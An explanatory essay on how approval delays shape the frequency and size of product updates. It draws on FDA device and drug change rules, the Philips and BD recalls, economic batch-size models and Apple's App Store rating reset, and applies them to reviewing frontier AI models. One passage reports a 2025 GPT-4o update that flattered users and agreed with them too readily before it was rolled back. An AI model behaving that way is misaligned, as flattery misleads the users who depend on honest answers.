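# How review latency shapes the pace and size of AI model updates

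## What review latency is and how products change after release

Review latency is the time from submitting a product or change for approval to the decision that allows its release. Makers of drugs and medical devices have long faced it, as have developers who sell through app stores. Companies that build the most capable AI models began to face it in 2026. Besides delaying a release, review latency can affect how a firm plans. A firm that expects to wait may update its product less often, put more into each update, or leave a known flaw unfixed.

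In June 2021 the Dutch company Philips recalled millions of breathing machines, including bedside devices that keep the airways of people with sleep apnea open at night. The foam that muffled the machines' noise could crumble, and patients could then breathe in particles or chemicals. In its recall notice, Philips promised to replace the foam with a new material and to ship the modified machines once regulators had cleared them. The company's newer DreamStation 2 already used a silicone-based foam, according to *FDA authorizes Philips PAP device repair program*, a notice from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine.

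The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, had to approve the repair. According to the FDA's timeline, Philips supplied test results on the replacement foam in June, and the agency agreed to a repair plan for the first-generation DreamStation in August. On September 1 Philips (2021) announced the approval and said it meant to finish the repairs and replacements within about 12 months. The review took roughly two months, much less than the time planned for the repairs, so it accounted for only part of a patient's wait.

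The review was not obviously too slow, either. FDA had agreed to the repair plan without knowing that a similar Philips device, sold outside the US with silicone-based foam, had failed a safety test for volatile chemicals. Its inspectors learned this when they visited a Philips factory between August and November 2021. A year later Philips reported a separate fault in another product line. In some repaired ventilators, the new foam could come away from its backing and block the air inlet. Fixes can have flaws of their own, which is the reason to review them. But spending more months reading files might not have helped here, since FDA learned of the failed test by going to the factory.

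### Telling the wait apart from cost, uncertainty and refusal

People who complain of slow approval often mean something other than the wait. They may mean the per-release cost, which is the fees, paperwork, testing and lost reputation that come with each release, however small the change. *Approaches to Design an Efficient, Predictable Global Post-approval Change Management System* (Vinther, Ramnarine and colleagues, 2024) describes how a drug company that sells worldwide may have to file the same manufacturing change with several dozen national agencies, each with its own document requirements. The company would bear that expense even if every agency answered overnight.

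Suppose instead that filing is free, every decision takes exactly 60 days, and a firm is allowed to have several submissions open at once. Each change then reaches users 60 days late, but the firm can still release as often as before. Much of the argument about review is muddled because real approval systems impose both filing costs and delays.

Not knowing how long the wait will be makes it harder for companies to plan. Vinther and colleagues report that national drug agencies do not commit to a date, and one agency may approve a change within months while another takes more than five years. A company that knows it will wait six months can schedule its factory accordingly, but if approval may take three months or five years, it has to keep making both the old and new versions until every country has approved the change.

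Measures of review time can differ in whether they include the days a firm spends answering the agency's questions. A count of the agency's own working time can leave those days out. Vinther and colleagues count from submission to final decision, because manufacturers have to plan around the date of that decision. Review latency, as defined above, also includes the days spent answering.

The risk of refusal can be tiny even where the wait is long. Vinther and colleagues mention an informal survey of major vaccine makers in which agencies approved more than 99% of the changes that needed approval in advance. This is thin evidence, both because the survey was informal and because the paper presents the position of the quality chiefs of 18 large drug companies, who want faster decisions. Even if the figure is accurate, review could still be useful, because companies screen changes internally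 before they file and might do so less carefully if nobody were going to check.

### How firms adapt

A firm can accept the delay and release every change late, or it can adapt in roughly four ways. It can lower its update cadence, meaning how often it releases changed versions of a product. It can use bundling, which is holding back several changes to release them together. It can decide that a correction is not worth the trouble and never release it, which is called a forgone fix. Or it can use an unreviewed channel, which is a way of changing a product's behavior that the review does not cover, such as a data file or a server setting.

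These leave different traces. Cadence and bundling show up, more or less, in release histories and approval records. A forgone fix produces no filing, so a researcher who counts approvals will miss it and has to ask firms directly or come across the flaw some other way. A firm that relies heavily on an unreviewed channel can look slow in approval records while its product changes every week.

A company can bundle several changes into one regulatory filing but release them separately. In April 2021 the medical device company BD announced a single filing for its Alaris infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into the bloodstream. The filing covered every modification since the last clearance, including new hardware and software, and was meant to "bring the regulatory clearance up to date". Clearance came in July 2023, some 27 months later, and BD (2023) then committed to repairing or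 replacing all the current Alaris devices in the US. But BD had planned to release its corrective software before FDA reviewed it, and the need to bring the clearance up to date suggests that hospitals already had some of the earlier modifications. Approval records would therefore show one event even though hospitals received the changes in several stages.

### Three ways of treating a change

Regulators rarely treat all changes the same way. Under prior approval, a firm may not release a change until the reviewer approves it. Under notify-and-release, the firm may release a change once it has told the reviewer, who checks it afterwards. For the smallest changes, the firm only has to keep a record, which the regulator can read later.

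US drug regulation has all three. FDA (2004) set the current tiers for manufacturing changes, based on how a change might affect a drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. For "major changes" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), the company files a prior approval supplement (an addition to the drug's original application) and may not distribute the altered product until FDA approves it. For brand-name drugs, FDA aims to decide most of these supplements within four months.

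A company files a moderate change as a "changes being effected" supplement. It must file some of these supplements at least 30 days before distributing the changed product, which gives FDA time to object. It may make other moderate changes as soon as FDA receives the supplement. Minor changes go into an annual report. eCFR's current *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* requires the company to tell FDA about every change to an approved condition, except variations the original approval already allowed.

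That exception contains the basic idea of a pre-agreed change plan, which lists future changes and the tests they must pass. The reviewer approves the plan in advance so that none of the changes needs a new review. The US version for devices is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

US rules for medical devices vary with the device's risk. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k), a filing that argues the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Although the filing is officially called a premarket notification, the process is a form of prior approval. According to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a firm whose change needs a new 510(k) may not distribute the changed device until FDA clears it. The firm must file at least 90 days before it plans to start selling.

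A firm must submit a new 510(k) when it makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change in the device's intended use. For other changes, the firm documents its reasoning internally and goes ahead. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) applies the same test to physical changes, including changes of material.

High-risk devices go through premarket approval (PMA), a fuller review that the Code of Federal Regulations gives FDA 180 days to complete. To change such a device, a firm files a PMA supplement. Archived FDA guidance lists several kinds, from 180-day supplements to 30-day notices. FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes a real-time supplement, which lets FDA and the firm settle some minor changes, including software changes, in a meeting or similar forum.

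| How the regulator treats the change | Drugs | Moderate-risk devices | High-risk devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Prior approval supplement (goal: four months) | New 510(k) (file at least 90 days before sale) | PMA supplement (180 days for the standard kind) |
| Notify-and-release | Changes being effected (at once, or after 30 days) | No general route | Special supplement (at once, after FDA's acknowledgment); 30-day notice |
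| Record only | Annual report | Internal documentation | Annual report, for changes FDA has agreed to treat this way |

The official limits are a poor guide to actual waits. BD's 27 months came under a scheme whose nominal figure is 90 days.

Under FDA's software guidance, a change that only strengthens cybersecurity will usually not need a new 510(k), and neither will one that only returns the software to the specification FDA last cleared. But a firm that alters a device to reduce a known risk, or in response to injuries, will probably need one, because a significant effect counts whether it is good or bad. A repair to a dangerous design is therefore more likely to wait for review than a cosmetic change. This makes some sense, because a change big enough to remove a hazard can also create one, but it delays the changes that patients most need.

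When only one of several changes needs clearance, FDA does let the firm release the others immediately, provided they work independently of it, which removes one reason to bundle changes. The firm must also compare each new version with the version FDA last cleared, not just with the previous one. This guards against cumulative drift, the gap between the last fully reviewed version and the one in use after many small changes.

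A fix lane would be a faster route through review, open only to corrections of known flaws. The closest equivalent for high-risk devices is the special "changes being effected" supplement, which lets a firm make certain safety improvements before FDA approves them. But in its conditions of approval, the agency limits the procedure to changes in labeling, quality control and manufacturing, and excludes changes to design or software. A rule in eCFR lets makers of biological products request a faster decision for public health reasons or when a delay would cause "extraordinary hardship", but these requests are not limited to fixes.

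In emergencies, companies sometimes release software fixes before regulators approve them. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that after some of its implanted heart pumps failed to restart, Medtronic offered hospitals a backup controller with modified software that the FDA had not yet approved. The company warned that the software had undergone only limited testing.

### What counts as an update to an AI model

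A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a company runs on its servers inside a lot of ordinary software. Either the weights or the software can change, and users may not be able to tell which did.

The largest kind of update is a newly trained model. The developer gathers data, trains the model on thousands of specialized chips, then tunes and tests it, which takes months. Further training is a smaller update that adjusts an existing model's weights, for instance to make it better at programming or to stop it from giving certain dangerous answers. This can take days or weeks, and sometimes longer for ambitious changes.

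Other updates don't change the model's weights. A system prompt is written instructions that the company places before every conversation, and an engineer can rewrite and deploy it within hours. A safety filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that screens users' requests or the main model's answers. Engineers may be able to make it stricter or looser within hours by changing one number, but training a new filter takes days or weeks. A rollback, which returns users to an earlier version, also takes hours if the company has kept that version ready to run.

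OpenAI used several of these within four days in 2025. On April 25 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and soon found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. It changed the system prompt on April 27 to reduce this behavior and began rolling back the update on April 28.

A fixed review period would weigh very unevenly on these updates. Thirty days would add a third to a three-month training project. Added to a prompt edit that takes one hour, the same thirty days would be a wait of 720 hours. The Philips comparison is instructive here as well. Even with instant approval, Philips would have needed about a year to get new foam into its machines, whereas a company that hosts its own model can change it for nearly all users in an evening. For a hosted model, then, review latency could be almost the entire delay between having a fix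 and delivering it. (Models whose weights anyone can download are another matter, since the developer cannot recall the copies.)

The device rules also suggest which questions will be hard. Rolling back a model closely resembles returning software to its last cleared specification, which FDA usually allows. If reviewers examine only the weights, developers could change the product's behavior through the system prompt or the filter without review. Many small training adjustments, each harmless alone, could add up to considerable drift.

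There is little direct evidence yet on how AI companies respond to delays in pre-deployment review, the outside examination of an AI model before its release to customers or the public. The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few government institutes had earlier tested some models under voluntary arrangements, but government review began in earnest only in 2026. Researchers can't conclude much from a few months of releases by a handful of companies, especially when the field's pace was changing for many other reasons. Drug and device regulators have handled product changes for decades, and app stores for years, so researchers can compare their records from before and after a rule changed. The incentives to bundle fixes or skip them may well be similar in AI, but the size of the effects may differ because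 a company can change a model much faster than a factory.

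## What economic models predict about delay, fees and batch size

A firm that saves up fixes and releases them together pays the per-release cost less often, but users live with the flaws for longer. Factory managers had much the same problem over a century ago. Setting up a machine to make a part cost money, which favored long production runs, but long runs left the factory with parts to store. In 1913 the engineer Ford Whitman Harris published a formula for the best size of run in the magazine *Factory*. Later writers lost track of the article, as Erlenkotter (2013) recounts in *Ford Whitman Harris's Economical Lot Size Model*, but the formula survived, and it applies to software fixes almost unchanged.

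### The best interval between releases

Suppose a firm's engineers finish r fixes a week, and each fix is worth v per week to the firm once users have it. Each release costs K. The firm submits a release every T weeks, and the reviewer takes L weeks to approve it. A fix that engineers finish just after a submission waits nearly T weeks for the next one, while a fix they finish just before a submission hardly waits at all, so the average is T/2. Every fix then waits another L weeks in review. Adding the cost of releases to the value lost in waiting gives

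cost per week = K/T + r·v·(T/2 + L)

A longer interval lowers the K/T term and raises the r·v·T/2 term. The cost is lowest where the slope with respect to T is zero, that is, where K/T² = r·v/2. Solving for T gives

best T = √(2K / (r·v))

The firm's best release interval does not depend on L, because review adds r·v·L to the weekly cost whatever interval the firm picks. A pure wait makes every fix late, but it does not by itself cause bundling.

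In inventory theory, too, the best order size does not depend on the lead time (the time between placing an order and receiving it) when that time is known, as the lecture slides in Bricker (2003), *EOQ Model*, show. According to the course notes *ISYE6334*, a longer lead time means a manager should reorder while more stock is left. It also adds a cost for goods in transit, which does not depend on order size. Fixes under review are like goods in transit because the firm has paid for them but nobody can use them yet.

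If a firm pays $4,000 per release and finishes one fix a week, each worth $2,000 a week, then K = 4, r = 1 and v = 2, with money in thousands of dollars. The best T is √(8/2), or 2 weeks, so each release contains two fixes. The firm spends $2,000 a week on releases and loses another $2,000 a week to waiting, for a total of $4,000 a week.

If the firm then faces a four-week review but can have several submissions open at once, it still does best to submit every two weeks. The average fix takes five weeks to reach users, up from one, and the weekly cost triples to $12,000. The release history would look the same, only four weeks later, so the harm would not be visible from update cadence alone.

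In this model, costs also rise slowly as the release interval moves away from the optimum. With no review, releasing every week or every four weeks would cost this firm $5,000 a week, only 25% above the minimum. A firm might well accept the extra cost to fit its sales calendar or its engineers' holidays. Release dates are therefore likely to be a noisy test of the formula, even if firms do weigh costs in roughly this way.

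### When a wait changes the schedule

T is independent of L only if the firm can submit a new version while an earlier one is still under review, which isn't always possible. A regulator may accept only one submission at a time, or engineers may need to know whether version 2 passed before they can finish version 3. The firm then cannot release more often than once per review. With a four-week review, the firm in the example has to lengthen its release interval from two weeks to four, which doubles each batch to four fixes. The average fix then waits six weeks, two for submission and four in review.

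Under this restriction, the firm's release interval is the longer of the review time and its own best interval. A one-week review would not change its two-week schedule. An eight-week review would force it to release every eight weeks, and the average wait would be 12 weeks, compared with nine if submissions could overlap. Latency therefore changes the release interval only when review takes longer than the interval the firm would otherwise choose, so firms that prefer frequent updates are affected at shorter review times.

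Reviewers may also take longer over a bigger batch, which adds to the delay. If a review takes two weeks plus half a week per change, the firm can have only one submission open, and one new change arrives each week, review time settles at four weeks. Four changes accumulate during each review, and reviewing them takes 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 weeks. If each change takes three quarters of a week, review time settles at eight weeks. At a full week per change, reviews keep getting longer because more changes accumulate during each one than during the last. A modest shortage of reviewers could therefore produce a very long wait.

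Latency can also slow the pace of updates by raising K, the cost of each submission. While a version is in review, engineers may have to freeze its code, or keep one copy unchanged for the reviewer and develop another. Vinther and colleagues describe drug makers with a similar burden, which keep both old and new versions in production. If each week in review adds $3,000 to the cost of a submission, a four-week review raises K from $4,000 to $16,000. Because the best interval is proportional to the square root of K, it doubles from two weeks to four.

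A fee has the same effect without any wait. If a regulator answered instantly but charged $12,000 per filing, K would again be 16 and the firm would again release every four weeks. Apple's App Store once reset an app's displayed rating with each new version, which penalized each release much as a fee would, so we can test the model by looking at what happened when that practice ended.

| Review arrangement | Weeks between releases | Fixes per release | Average wait (weeks) | Cost per week |
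|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2 | 2 | 1 | $4,000 |
| Four-week wait, overlapping submissions | 2 | 2 | 5 | $12,000 |
| Four-week wait, one submission at a time | 4 | 4 | 6 | $13,000 |
| Four-week wait, $3,000 a week in upkeep | 4 | 4 | 6 | $16,000 |
| Instant answer, $12,000 fee | 4 | 4 | 2 | $8,000 |

Three different arrangements lead to a release every four weeks. A researcher who sees only that a firm slowed from two weeks to four cannot tell which one caused it, and the remedies differ. Waiving the fee would restore the two-week schedule in the last row, but it would not help a firm that is allowed only one open submission.

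How much waiting adds to K is uncertain. Software engineers commonly believe that a problem becomes harder to fix the longer it stays in a system, which would mean that delay adds a lot of work. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for this effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence of it. They measured the effort of resolving a problem in a later phase of a project, not the effort of keeping a finished fix on hold, but their result is a good reason not to assume that this upkeep is large.

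### Fixes that firms never submit

In the interval model, a fix stays valuable forever, so a delay never makes it worthless. Real fixes have a limited life because the firm may replace the product in a few months or customers may find their own way around the flaw.

Take a fix that is worth $2,000 a week for the next 12 weeks and costs $15,000 to submit. With no wait it brings in $24,000, so the firm submits it. With a six-week wait only six useful weeks remain. The fix is then worth $12,000, less than it costs to submit, and the firm drops it. In general, if a fix has M weeks of life and costs S to submit, a firm will submit it only if

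v·(M − L) > S

Here the firm abandons the fix if the wait exceeds 12 − 15/2 = 4.5 weeks. It still makes a profit of $1,000 with a four-week wait, but with a five-week wait it abandons the fix. A five-week wait would only delay a longer-lived or more valuable fix.

A lower submission cost can make a fix worth submitting, just as a shorter wait can. If submission cost $10,000, the firm would accept a wait of up to seven weeks, so it would submit the fix despite the six-week review. Bundling can also make submission worthwhile. Two such fixes, ready at the same time, are together worth $24,000 after a six-week wait, and one $15,000 filing covers both. A regulator that forbade bundling to keep reviews simple might end up with fewer fixes.

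When review latency leads a firm to abandon short-lived fixes, its releases can become both less frequent and smaller. Suppose the firm in the earlier example abandons half its fixes, so that r falls from 1 to 0.5. Its best interval lengthens from 2 weeks to about 2.8, but each release now contains only 1.4 fixes on average, down from 2. Someone looking for bundling would not find it, even though review had changed the firm's behavior considerably.

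An unpredictable wait can encourage a firm to submit a fix. Suppose a regulator answers 70% of submissions at once and the rest after 20 weeks. The average wait is still six weeks, but the 12-week fix now has a 70% chance of earning the full $24,000, or $16,800 on average, so the firm submits it. It would not do so if every wait were six weeks. This applies only to a fix that a firm can switch on whenever approval arrives, not to one that needs a factory scheduled around it.

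These calculations use a fix's value to the firm, which may be less than its value to users. If a flaw costs users $2,000 a week but costs the firm only $1,000 a week in complaints and lost sales, the 12-week fix is worth $12,000 to the firm even with no wait, so the firm will not spend $15,000 to submit it. Faster review would not help those users, though a lower submission cost might. Because v measures only value to the firm, a firm's estimate of it is a poor guide to which urgent fixes for AI models should skip the queue.

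### Why larger batches are riskier

If each change independently has a 5% chance of containing a fault, a release with two changes has about a 90% chance (0.95²) of having no faults. With ten changes, that chance falls to about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

Splitting a batch limits how many good changes a bad one can hold up, but it doesn't make the changes any better. Five releases of two changes each have the same 60% chance of being sound throughout as one release of ten, and the expected number of faults is 0.5 in both cases.

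If each change has a 5% chance of containing a fault and a reviewer rejects any release with a fault in it, a sound change passes at the first attempt 95% of the time in a batch of two, where only one other change could cause a rejection. In a batch of ten, nine others could, and the sound change passes only 63% of the time. If review takes four weeks, each rejection delays every change in the batch by at least four weeks. Users also lose the good changes if a fault escapes review and the firm has to roll back the release.

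Faults are also harder to find in a larger batch. Two changes form only one pair that can interact, while ten form 45, so engineers who see a new problem after a ten-change release have many more possible causes to check.

The 5% figure may not stay fixed, however. A firm that releases twice a year has time for longer tests than one that releases every fortnight, and may catch more faults per change. Each update also makes work for some users, such as a hospital that has to retrain its staff. For them, a few large releases might be better even at somewhat higher risk. The calculation is a stronger argument against large batches where a firm can test quickly and users barely notice an update.

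### Cheap patches and worse first versions

The discussion so far takes the first version of the product as given. But a firm that knows it can easily repair a product has less reason to get it right before release, so a wait for approval could lead to better first versions.

In *Sell First Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) model a software company that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards. The company has to pay to develop a patch, but sending it to one more customer costs almost nothing, so patching becomes more worthwhile as the number of customers grows. This gives the company an incentive to release early with more bugs, build up a market, and patch later.

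Unlike a software vendor, a manufacturer of physical goods has to repair each copy, and the Philips recall is an extreme case. In the published version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist therefore releases a buggier product than a maker of physical goods with comparable costs, but invests more in support afterwards.

The model does not include a regulator, but requiring approval for patches could change the company's choice. Suppose a firm discovers a flaw just before launch and needs a week to fix it. Postponing the launch would cost $10,000 in sales. Launching anyway would cost $2,000 a week until a patch arrives, plus $4,000 to release the patch. If patches need no approval, the flaw lasts one week and launching costs $6,000, so the firm launches. If approval takes four weeks, the flaw lasts five weeks and launching costs $14,000, so the firm fixes the product first. Postponing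 becomes the less expensive option when review takes longer than two weeks.

Latency can therefore improve first versions, but only where the firm could have found the flaws before launch. Many flaws come to light only in use, and for these the same wait prolongs the harm. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, modeled release timing given that software makers increasingly depend on customers' error reports to find defects. A firm that holds a product back to perfect it also postpones those reports.

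Cleaner first versions are not necessarily better for society, either. In the model of Arora and colleagues, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society, because customers benefit from getting even a flawed product sooner. When two firms compete, the one whose product customers value more enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first and more investment in patches. If flaws also harm people who never bought the software, a later and cleaner release could be better.

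*Patching the Cloud* extends the model to software that a company runs itself, as most frontier AI developers do. It finds that such a company does best to release earlier and with more defects than a company whose customers run the software, and to patch a smaller share of the defects, even though it bears more of the cost of defects itself. If that carries over to AI, slow approval of patches would affect companies that otherwise have strong reasons to release early.

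When customers run software themselves, a patch waits again after release, until the customer installs it. *Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models a vendor that decides when to release security patches and a customer firm that decides when to install them. Installing patches is costly, so the customer has a reason to install them in batches, even though unpatched holes expose it to attack. The total loss is lowest when the release and installation schedules are synchronized, but they may not be if each side chooses its own. Review latency could disrupt synchronized schedules. If a hospital installs patches once a quarter, a patch that leaves review one day too late waits another three months. For a hosted product, the wait between release and installation is close to zero.

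### Approval as a game between firm and regulator

In the interval model, the reviewer approves everything and learns nothing, so waiting only does harm. Real reviewers exist because some changes are bad and firms often know more about them than anyone else. Game-theoretic models include this difference in knowledge and give rather different results on timing.

Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a firm whose product is either strong or weak. The firm knows which type it has, but the regulator knows only the odds. Neither knows the product's true quality for certain. The firm can run up to two tests, whose results are public, before it submits or withdraws the product. Tests and submissions cost money. The regulator wants good products on the market but has a higher standard than the firm.

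A numerical example that satisfies the model's conditions shows how this affects timing. Suppose a product's quality is its chance of passing a test, and the regulator requires an expected quality of at least 0.36. Before testing, a strong product has an expected quality of 1/3 and a weak one 1/6. One successful test raises these to 0.43 and 0.29. The regulator would like to approve the strong product and refuse the weak one, but their public records are identical.

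If the regulator believes that half of all products are strong, it expects a product with one successful test to have a quality of 0.38. That is high enough for approval, so every firm with a success submits at once. If the regulator believes that only one in five is strong, the expected quality is 0.33, which is too low. When submitting is cheap, the regulator then rejects all early submissions, and even firms with strong products run a second test. A pessimistic regulator therefore delays good products before they are submitted. Review latency does not include this delay, so a regulator could become much stricter without any increase in its measured latency.

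Higher submission costs have a benefit here, because a firm that pays a lot to submit is probably confident in its product, which makes the regulator readier to approve it. But the regulator also approves more bad products. In the interval model, by contrast, lowering K is always an improvement. Carpenter and Ting tested their predictions about mistaken approvals against the FDA's decisions on new drugs and found consistent support, but they did not test the prediction about delay. Paying a high submission cost is probably a weaker signal of confidence for a small fix to a product the regulator has already examined, since the firm has less to hide.

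Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, leave out the firm's private knowledge and focus on who pays for evidence. The firm pays for research, which everyone can see. Approval is permanent, and the firm profits from it whether or not the product is good. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. As results come in, both sides revise their estimate of the chance that the product is good, and the firm abandons the project if that estimate falls too low.

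Suppose a regulator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 3 from approving a bad one. It breaks even when the product is 75% likely to be good. If the firm can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops research and applies at exactly 75%. But a regulator that can always send the firm back for more evidence will hold out for more than 75%, because the firm pays for the research. This higher standard makes the firm give up sooner when early results are poor. If the firm gives up on a fix, it never releases it, even if the reviewer would have charged no fee and answered the same day.

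A regulator can do better by committing to a standard before the research begins. It then sets a lower standard than it would insist on later, so that the firm doesn't quit too early, and both sides gain. This supports telling companies in advance which tests a change must pass, as a pre-agreed change plan does.

How strict approval should be depends on what the research costs. If research were free and nobody minded waiting, a regulator with a fixed standard would make no mistakes. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive or delay is harmful, society often does better if the firm decides when to apply and the regulator cannot demand more research. Their model assumes that approval is permanent, which fits hosted software poorly because the company can roll back an update.

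*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator that can order a product off the market if bad enough news emerges after its release. People keep learning about the product once it is released, possibly faster or slower than before. The best policy sets one cutoff for abandoning the product during research, one for releasing it, and one for withdrawing it. A firm with no regulation and no legal liability would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

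Henry and colleagues find that the best timing for approval and withdrawal depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If those benefits are large, firms do too little research, because they bear its full cost but collect only part of the gain. The regulator should then encourage research by approving products earlier and being slower to withdraw them. If the outside benefits are small, the regulator should keep to the stricter standards that would be best for society and use liability to discourage excessive research. Henry and colleagues illustrate lenient approval backed by liability with the Boeing 737 MAX, which US regulators authorized after less than two years of tests. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, which shows that learning about a product after its release can do terrible harm.

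A regulator's power to withdraw a product can slow its release. When research is cheap, a firm that fears withdrawal may delay its launch to gather more evidence, so that its product stays on sale longer. Moving checks from before release to after it might therefore save less time than a regulator expects.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, work out when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decisions. In their two-period model, some information appears only after a firm has gone ahead with an activity, but undoing it by then is costly. The case for such a promise is presumably weaker for hosted software, because returning users to the previous version is usually cheap, while separating two merged companies is slow and expensive.

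## Natural experiments: app store rules and drug review deadlines

Until September 2017, updating an iPhone app reset its displayed rating, which was a penalty on each release rather than a delay. Apple's App Store showed the average score, from one to five stars, for the current version only, so each update changed the display to "No Ratings" until at least five customers had rated the new version.

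Developers complained for years that releasing an update reset their app's rating. Philip Schiller, the Apple executive then in charge of the store, described their choice as "fix some bugs and blow away my ratings or keep my high rating". In the summer of 2017 Apple unexpectedly announced that developers could keep the old rating when they released an update. The rule took effect on September 19, with the iOS 11 operating system. Developers had not chosen the change and had little time to plan for it, which makes it a natural experiment, an outside event that researchers can use much like a deliberate trial.

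### What happened when Apple stopped wiping ratings

Leyden (2021), in *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives*, tracked apps weekly for a year before and a year after the change. To exclude abandoned apps and hobby projects, Leyden kept only those that had ranked in the top 200 of a category list for at least four weeks and for at least a quarter of their time in the store. This left 1.48 million observations, each of one app in one week.

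Leyden compared how updates changed among apps with different ratings, because a simple before-and-after count would have mixed the effect of the new rule with everything else that changed, including the operating system Apple released the same day. A developer with a 4.7-star app had more to lose from a reset than one with a 3-star app, so ending the reset should have increased updates most among highly rated apps. The statistical model also includes a term for each app, to account for lasting differences such as an unusually energetic developer, and a term for each category in each week, to account for anything that affected a whole category, such as games, at the same time.

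Before the change, each additional star went with a 1.65-point lower chance of an update in a given week. Afterwards this gap shrank by 1.07 points per star. For an app with the average rating of about four stars, that comes to 4.3 percentage points, a rise of about 33% on the earlier weekly chance of 12.7%. Leyden translates this into a move from one update every two months to one every six weeks. (The paper prints the rise as "0.043 percentage point", but its own coefficients imply 4.3 points.)

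The shift came immediately and lasted through the following year. Leyden found nearly the same shift after excluding the summer of 2017, when developers who had heard the announcement might have been holding updates back. The response was almost three times as strong among ordinary apps as among the quarter with the best download rankings. This fits the explanation, since a famous app depends less on its ratings to find customers. How quickly an app collected new ratings determined how long the penalty lasted, but it made little difference in the main estimates.

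In the release-interval model, the best interval grows with the square root of the per-release cost, so an interval a third longer implies a cost about 80% higher. If developers behaved as the model predicts, losing a rating added nearly as much to that cost as everything else involved in releasing an update.

### How far to trust the 33%

The actual share of apps updated in a given week rose much less, from 12.7% to 13.5%, or from one update every 7.9 weeks to one every 7.4. Both results can be right, because Leyden's model removes changes common to a whole category, and updates might have become rarer without the new rule.

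But the 33% also depends on a debatable assumption. It comes from multiplying 1.07 points by four stars, which assumes that the reset had no effect on an app with zero stars, even though the lowest possible rating is one. Leyden's theory suggests that the reset encouraged developers of bad apps to update, because customers may prefer an app with no rating to one with two stars. Jabr and colleagues later found, in work Leyden cites, that demand for poorly rated apps rose after a reset, while demand for highly rated ones fell. If customers treat "No Ratings" like two stars, the effect on a four-star app is about 2.1 points, or 17%, and if they treat it like three stars, the effect is only 8%.

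Apps without a displayed rating are another possible comparison, since their developers had no stars to lose. In the paper's appendix, their updating rose by 4.0 points on the same scale, almost as much as the 4.3 points for an average-rated app. This comparison is also imperfect, because the share of observations with no rating fell from 30% to 7% once developers could keep their stars, so the unrated apps before and after were probably quite different. Still, the similar rise is a reason to trust the direction of Leyden's result more than its size.

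Leyden's 2025 summary, *platform design can stifle innovation*, reports that updates increased by roughly 35%, from one every seven weeks to one every five and a half. These figures differ slightly from those in the journal version of the study published that year. In *The Fate of the App*, Gutt, Neumann and colleagues (2020) separately studied the same reset and also found substantial drawbacks for the store's best-performing apps.

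### Bundled or never made

A developer who released fewer updates under the reset might have bundled the same work into them or done less work. Users lose either way, but they lose more if a fix never arrives. Leyden tried to distinguish the two explanations by looking only at the roughly 193,000 weeks in which a developer released an update and testing whether small updates became relatively more common after the reset ended.

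If developers had been bundling fixes with features, the share of small updates should have risen after the reset ended. Under the reset, a small fix lost an app as many stars as a big new feature, so it made sense to hold the fix until the feature was ready. Without the reset, developers could release the fix on its own. If developers had instead been doing less work, the effect would depend on which work they had dropped. Those who had skipped bug fixes would now release more of them, which would also raise the share of small updates, while those who had skipped new features would release more features, which would lower it. A rise in small updates therefore can't distinguish bundling from skipped fixes, but the absence of a rise would be evidence against bundling.

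Leyden classified the updates in two ways. The first used version numbers, counting a move from 12.1 to 13.0 as major and one from 12.1 to 12.2 as minor. By this measure, minor updates became relatively more common among highly rated apps, and the change was statistically significant. The second used a computer program to sort updates into new features and bug fixes based on developers' release notes. By this measure, the increase in bug fixes was not statistically significant. Leyden takes these results as suggestive but inconclusive evidence that the reset reduced developers' effort and did not merely delay their updates.

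The two measures disagree partly because developers can number versions however they like. By version number, 94% of updates were minor, while by the notes only 60% were bug fixes. About two-fifths of the updates with minor version numbers added features, according to the notes. The program that read the notes also made mistakes. In a test on 245 hand-labeled notes, it was right only 55% of the time when it labeled an update as a new feature.

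The two estimates are almost identical, at 0.43 points per star for version numbers and 0.40 for release notes, but the second is less precise. When Leyden also accounts for how many ratings each app has, both estimates grow and become significant. In a narrower sample of higher-ranked apps, neither is significant. This is weak evidence for lost work, because a noisy measure can easily miss a small amount of bundling.

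The 2025 version has somewhat better evidence. According to Leyden's summary, the reset had reduced both feature updates and bug fixes, and after it ended, apps' average ratings and the number of new ratings both rose. If developers had only been saving up the same work, quality should have improved less. But developers could now keep good ratings and wipe bad ones, which could raise displayed averages even if no app got better.

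### Apple's reviewed store and Google's open one

Leyden's study shows that developers respond to a per-release cost, but it hardly deals with Apple's review process. One can learn about review itself by comparing Apple with Google. In the early 2010s Apple examined every update before release and stated in its guidelines that it would reject apps with bugs. Google let developers publish immediately and often checked apps afterwards, which was close to notify-and-release. Google began reviewing submissions before publication only in 2015, according to Quartz's *Apple's App Store approval time has gotten much faster, developers report*.

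Comino, Manenti and Mariuzzo (2018), in *Updates Management in Mobile Applications*, compared the 1,000 most downloaded apps in Apple's app store with the 1,000 most downloaded in Google's, in five European countries from September 2013 to February 2014. Developers updated these apps every 58 days on average in Apple's store and every 13 days in Google's.

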